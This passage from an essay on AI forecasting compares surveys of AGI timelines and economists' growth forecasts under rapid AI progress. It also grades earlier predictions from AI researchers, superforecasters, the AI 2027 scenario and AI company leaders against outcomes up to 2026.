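Question format had an extreme effect in an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, described in the EA Forum post. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The LEAP author sees this as a problem specific to very small probabilities. That seems right, and there is no reason to expect so large a gap in AGI forecasts. But LEAP's definition mentions both tasks and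 occupations, so the AI Impacts result suggests that the same experts might have given dates other than 2050 if the question had been worded differently.

#### Metaculus

The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and see how accurate they were. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on forecasts from about 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on forecasts from about 1,900.

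| Who | When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if it does before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if it does before 2100 | 2050 |
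| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |

The roughly 15-year gap between Metaculus users and LEAP's superforecasters is hard to attribute to skill, since both groups care about accuracy. The groups answered different questions, and a system could pass Metaculus's tests before it beats professionals in every office occupation at a reasonable price, and before a panel agrees that it does. The groups may also differ in outlook, because people choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who spend time on AGI questions probably expect AGI sooner than most. The EA Forum post calls Metaculus's AI forecasts aggressive. Yet in 2025 Metaculus users expected a reliable household robot in mid-2032, well after LEAP's "slow" scenario had less capable robots in some homes. This supports the post's complaint that the scenario wasn't slow.

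All these forecasts predate METR's assessment of Anthropic and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. LEAP's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June, covered risks and did not repeat the questions about AGI or Silver's scale. The AI Futures Project moved its dates by a year or more within days of METR's report, but its members follow such evidence full time. LEAP's experts changed their view of AI's impact by a fifth of a level in nine months, so a shift of decades in their next answer would be surprising.

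### What economists expect from very capable AI

Even if AI soon surpasses people in most fields, the economy may change less than the word "revolution" suggests. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups about both AI's abilities and the economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast the American economy as they expected it to turn out, then under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030 similar to LEAP's. They also gave their own probability for each scenario, which avoids the confusion over vote shares.

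In the rapid scenario, AI shortens research projects from years to months or days, surpasses every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do at a cost and reliability similar to a person's, not how quickly people adopt it.

| | Growth in US GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Usual long-run projections by governments and private forecasters | 1.7% |
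| Median forecast in all five groups | 2.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% |
| Experts overall, if AI progress is rapid | About 4% |

On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. According to Karger and colleagues, AI would cause roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million lost jobs.

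An economy that grows by 4% a year doubles in 18 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Growth of 4% would make people much richer, but the United States grew at a similar pace after the Second World War. Crafts estimates that electricity added less than the extra 1.5 percentage points in the 1920s, and that information technology added slightly more in the late 1990s. So even if AI surpassed people at most tasks, its effect on growth would resemble that of electricity or information technology in their best years, but last longer. If the world economy grew by 4% a year, it would be 2.2 times as large after 20 years, and Karnofsky would lose his bet with Caplan.

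Growth figures may understate such a change, as they did with industrialisation. Estimates from economic models also differ far more than the medians suggest. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity after AGI could grow by more than 18% a year. The respondents' answers also varied much more under the rapid scenario than in their ordinary forecasts, so the 4% is the middle of a wide range of opinion.

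#### Where the disagreement comes from

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether people's economic forecasts differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do. A variance decomposition estimates how much of the spread in forecasts comes from each disagreement.

In a simplified case with only two scenarios, rapid and slower progress, a forecaster's overall growth forecast is the average of the growth expected in each, weighted by its probability. In an example with invented numbers, two economists both expect growth of 4% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.8%. If both instead give rapid progress a 25% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 12%, their forecasts are 2.25% and 4.5%, almost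 four times as far apart. A decomposition measures how much of the spread across all forecasters comes from disagreement about the chance of rapid progress and how much from disagreement about growth in each scenario.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run comes mainly from differing views on the economic effects of highly capable AI. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree chiefly about how fast AI will improve. Profession explains little of the disagreement, despite the common picture of sceptical economists and enthusiastic engineers. Views differed more within each group than between groups, and LEAP found much the same. When its researchers compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs on each question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance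 alone would produce about 20.

The result follows partly from how little growth the typical respondent expects AI to add. If she expects rapid progress to raise growth from 2.5% to 4%, becoming certain of that progress would raise her forecast by at most 1.5 percentage points. Someone who expects 12% growth in that case would raise theirs by far more. For the typical respondent, another leap in METR's time horizons or another famous proof is therefore weak evidence about the size of the change, even if it is strong evidence that AI will soon outdo people. To expect a much larger change, she would need to see AI affect output, wages or employment.

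The scenarios may also miss some disagreement about capability, because they describe AI in 2030 while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Of two economists who agree on what AI will do in 2030, one may imagine roughly that level of ability spreading through the economy for 20 years, and the other may imagine AI improving until no human can contribute to research at all. Their growth forecasts for 2050 will be far apart, and a decomposition that uses only the 2030 scenarios will attribute the whole difference to disagreement about economics.

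## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check the economists' forecasts for 2050. But for more than sixty years, people have been predicting when machines would match human workers, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it. Researchers in other fields made similar mistakes. In 1958 the physicist John Cockcroft announced that his team had achieved controlled nuclear fusion and said commercial fusion power was two decades away. He had to withdraw the announcement within months.

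In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' dates looked just like other people's, but later agreed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar pattern called Platt's Law, after Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. That is soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

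These failures show that experts predicted the date of AGI poorly, but not that their next prediction will also be too early. Suppose researchers had said "in twenty years" every year since 1956, and AGI arrives in 2040. Their predictions would have been too early before 2020 and too late after it, even though they never changed their method. Decades without AGI lower the chance that it will arrive next year, but only gradually, as Davidson's formula shows.

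### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. By Alexander's count in 2023, six milestones had come earlier than the median prediction and six were late, though the dates in his table suggest eight were late. The experts had correctly predicted 2023 for the essay. The only result outside their 90% range was AI's failure to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

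Grace repeated the questions in 2022, with mostly new respondents. This time, all nine milestones that AI had reached came earlier than predicted, eight of them outside the 90% range. Some had happened before the survey. For example, a program beat poker champions in 2019, but the median expert expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the experts had thought would take four to ten years.

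The experts may have been picking a number of years that sounded right for each milestone, as Platt's Law suggests. Their median date moved three years later between the surveys. It would not have moved if they had kept to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same number of years. An expert who always says "six years" for a moderately hard task will be nearly right if it takes seven years, but will be off by almost six years if asked again just before it happens.

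The 2016 survey also looks worse now than it did in 2023. Its median date for AI proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was 2066, and AI has probably done that already, about 40 years early. Alexander could not have counted this miss in 2023, because the milestones experts consider hardest are usually the last that can be graded.

### Forecasts made since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored more careful forecasts from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. The tournament had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. For the AI questions, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

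| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend or assumed no change. The group's median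 forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

More recent forecasts come from LEAP, the institute's monthly panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a panellist who writes about AI, compares his own and others' forecasts with results up to October. He concludes that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

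| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% (median LEAP expert); 23% (Todd) | At least 33%; Todd gives 53% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
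| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Probably September 2026 |

Some of these outcomes are more certain than others. The 40% on FrontierMath came before Epoch corrected the test, so AI had passed Todd's forecast a year early on the version he was forecasting. The 94% came after the corrections, and they may explain part of the later rise. Three hours is well above the 80% horizon that METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Todd's figure for April presumably refers to Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May. The revenue figure is consistent with separate reports of over $40 billion for OpenAI and about $65 billion for Anthropic.

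The programming result is less certain. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, a level the median expert had expected only by the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's developers keep changing the problems, so the two figures may refer to different sets. Both are far above the forecast of 14%.

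But 33% was only five of 15 problems, which is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The question also counts the best score any model achieves, so luck can only raise the outcome. A reader of the institute's post added that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, and GPT-5.2 increased that total by only two.

The largest error was in mathematics. Todd cites a survey forecast of 2054 for an achievement such as solving a Millennium problem. Mathematicians have not yet given a formal verdict on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that forecast hard to defend. Todd himself had put the chance of such an achievement by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a bigger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas.

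### Why a rise from 2% to 4% can matter

Todd gives two reasons why he predicted slower progress than occurred. AI had improved faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how much progress small gains on a hard benchmark represent. If ability grows steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%.

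The reason is the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use to relate ability to benchmark scores. On that curve, each equal gain in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and a score of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, which is roughly double. The table compares scores if the odds keep doubling at the same rate with scores that rise by two percentage points each time.

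| Equal steps after a score of 2% | Odds grow by the same factor | Two points added each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 42% | 12% |
| 7 | 75% | 16% |
| 9 | 93% | 20% |

A forecaster who measures progress in percentage points will think AI has barely begun to improve on the test, when it is already a tenth of the way from 2% to 96%. This mistake can make forecasts much too slow even when the forecaster is right about the pace of progress.

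However, the method works only if the scores are reliable. On a test with 50 problems, doubling from 2% to 4% takes just one more correct answer, which could easily be luck. The curve also has a different shape if a few problems are much harder than the rest. In a survey about 2025, some forecasters used this kind of reasoning to predict that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, would quickly approach the maximum. The survey's median forecast was 88%, but the best model reached only 81%.

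The same arithmetic might apply to adoption. If adoption keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI in 2031. If the odds keep growing by the same factor instead, firms would reach that level around the end of 2029. Two Census figures are too few to choose between these dates, but the gap between the dates shows that slow growth in percentage points isn't necessarily slow diffusion.

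### Forecasters who were closer

That survey about 2025 is the best evidence against the idea that everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts for 2025 with the results.

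| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
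| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents predicted benchmark scores fairly well. They expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which is higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. But those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so we can't use these results to judge whose long-run dates to believe.

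The respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date, and about $6.4 billion would have been better. But in many of the written explanations, respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the better starting figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

They also did no better than chance on OpenAI's danger ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar threats, and all three rose. Their average Brier score was 0.26, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

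### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

Forecasters can also predict faster progress than actually happens. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first year of the group's scenario with what happened.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
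| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

For each measure, the group calculated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when they published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the valuation would reach $500 billion in two months, but it took about six, or about a third of the predicted pace. Averaging across categories, the group put overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

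The lowest scores don't always mean that progress was slow. The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was 17%, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting speed-up, as one member explained in a comment on Second Thoughts. The score for time horizons depends on which forecast is used, because the group mistakenly published the wrong line in its original graph. METR's results were at 104% of the pace in the group's model, but 66% of the pace on the published line.

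In August the group raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and estimated research speed-up separately for public and internal models. Because of these changes, the higher estimate doesn't show that AI had caught up. The scenario's least accurate predictions included public attention to AI, which hardly rose on the group's chosen measure, and a Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects, which apparently never happened. Revenue was higher than predicted. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

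The group uses the pace to adjust its dates. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and becomes superintelligent during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gives the resulting forecast for AGI as 2029 to 2032. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its dates earlier again, towards 2027, having changed direction within about a year.

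*AI 2027* scored well on its predictions for 2025 and early 2026, but that is little evidence for its boldest claim, that automated coding will lead to superintelligence within a year, because someone who expected progress to stall in 2027 could have made the same predictions about revenue and benchmarks. Naam adds that on OpenAI's internal work, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted.

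#### Late or wrong?

The leaders of AI companies made bolder predictions with shorter deadlines, and several were wrong. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tally from the AI Forecast Ledger, lists five well-known forecasts whose dates have passed. It counts one as a success, the forecast that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. The failures were Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

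Five prominent forecasts are too few to give a success rate, and some of these misses are worse than others. Hinton's forecast was badly wrong about a whole profession. Amodei's may only have been early, at least for his own company, Anthropic. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, although the company later put the share at over 80% for May. Also in January, Amodei predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, a deadline that has not quite passed.

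Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what company leaders say will happen in six months will take six to 18. This fits Amodei's record on code better than Musk's on general intelligence. The rule is based on near-term forecasts, so nobody knows whether a five-year forecast from the same people would be three times too short or simply wrong.

### What forecasters underestimated

Most of the recent underestimates concern AI's performance on tests, a pattern that predates the LEAP panel. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament with prize money had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Metaculus forecasts were still more accurate than a simple base-rate formula, though Alexander reports that the improvement on 56 AI questions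 was only about 70% as large as on all 1,373 questions studied.

Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Forecasters who assume that next year's economy will resemble this year's are usually right, so a correct forecast of normal growth in 2026 is weak evidence for normal growth in 2040.

Revenue doesn't fit well into either group, because it depends on customers as well as test scores, yet forecasters badly underestimated it. But a company's revenue can grow fivefold and still be too small to noticeably affect national output. Public concern about AI stayed far lower than the 421 respondents expected, even though their forecasts for the technology were about right or too low.

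The evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress is therefore mostly about whether language models will outpace people, and hardly any of it addresses whether AI will be the biggest technological change in history.

### Should forecasters now expect faster progress?

If current forecasts are corrected by the size of past errors, the result depends mostly on which past forecast one picks. In August 2025 Todd expected 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, a little over five years later, and AI reached 94% in about 13 months, a fifth of the time. LEAP's median date for AGI, 2050, was 24 years away when the panel gave it. Dividing that by five gives a date of about 2031, but if only half of the remaining time depends on the kind of ability that benchmarks measure, the corrected date is about 2040. A correction based on the pace of actual progress relative to *AI 2027* would instead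 make the date later.

The superforecasters' errors on the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were also not independent, because better training methods can raise scores on all four tests at once. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur. If the results were certain to occur together or not at all, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a poor forecast, but one underestimate of how fast language models would improve could explain most of it.

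The questions were not a random sample either. Researchers write benchmarks for tasks that AI is starting to do, and developers then train models to do well on them. A survey with more questions about laundry and Angry Birds would make forecasters look less pessimistic. The form of a question also matters, because a prediction that something will happen within a year can be too early but not too late. Each year the State of AI Report (2026) predicts specific events for the next 12 months. By its own grading, 33 of 69 predictions came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed, often because the event came later. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the trade war between America and China, which happened by 2022.

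The people who publish reviews of forecasts are not a neutral sample either. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and the *AI 2027* group graded its own predictions. Both were open about their mistakes, but a writer whose expectations had failed completely would have less reason to publish a scorecard. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) is one reader's review of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rated three major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four, including the essay's main prediction, were open or too early to grade.

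Some forecasters also attract attention because their forecasts came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post about the years to 2026 was accurate enough to read like a slightly garbled history. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. If a thousand people write such scenarios and each has a 1% chance of looking prescient by luck, about ten will. Kokotajlo's record probably reflects skill as well, but we can't measure how much without examining the forgotten scenarios too.

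Even forecasters with real skill at predicting one year ahead may not be good at predicting ten years ahead. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions with known answers had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks. A forecast for next year depends mainly on models already in training, but one for 2036 also depends on discoveries, laws, wars and the supply of electricity.

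Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model shows that a forecast can be right about the next few years and still give a doubtful date. She correctly expected developers to buy enormous amounts of computing power and AI to improve as a result. But according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she assumed that better methods would add about 30% a year to what developers could do with the same computing power, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the lower rate gives about a fourfold gain and the higher rate more than 240-fold. Her figure came largely from a study of progress on AlexNet, an easier task where researchers had already found most of the simple gains. Methods improved much faster on the harder problems at the frontier, which still had a lot of room for improvement.

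Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Ajeya Cotra's date for AGI, around the 2050s, was twenty years too late. It compares her date with newer forecasts, since nobody has built AGI by her definition. There is good evidence that she misjudged how fast AI methods would improve, but we don't yet know whether correcting that error gives the right date.

Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he was using the faster trend and reading low benchmark scores properly, and that his forecasts then became more accurate. If he now moved his forecasts earlier again because he had expected progress to be too slow in early 2025, he would be correcting the same error twice. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly tells readers that past predictive failures are not what matters. This goes a little too far, because repeated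 errors are a good reason to widen the range of possible dates and to check whether a slow forecast depends on a measured trend suddenly weakening, as LEAP's forecasts for time horizons seemed to.

The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will test their views on AGI better than another benchmark score would, although it is only one question and depends on one person's judgement.
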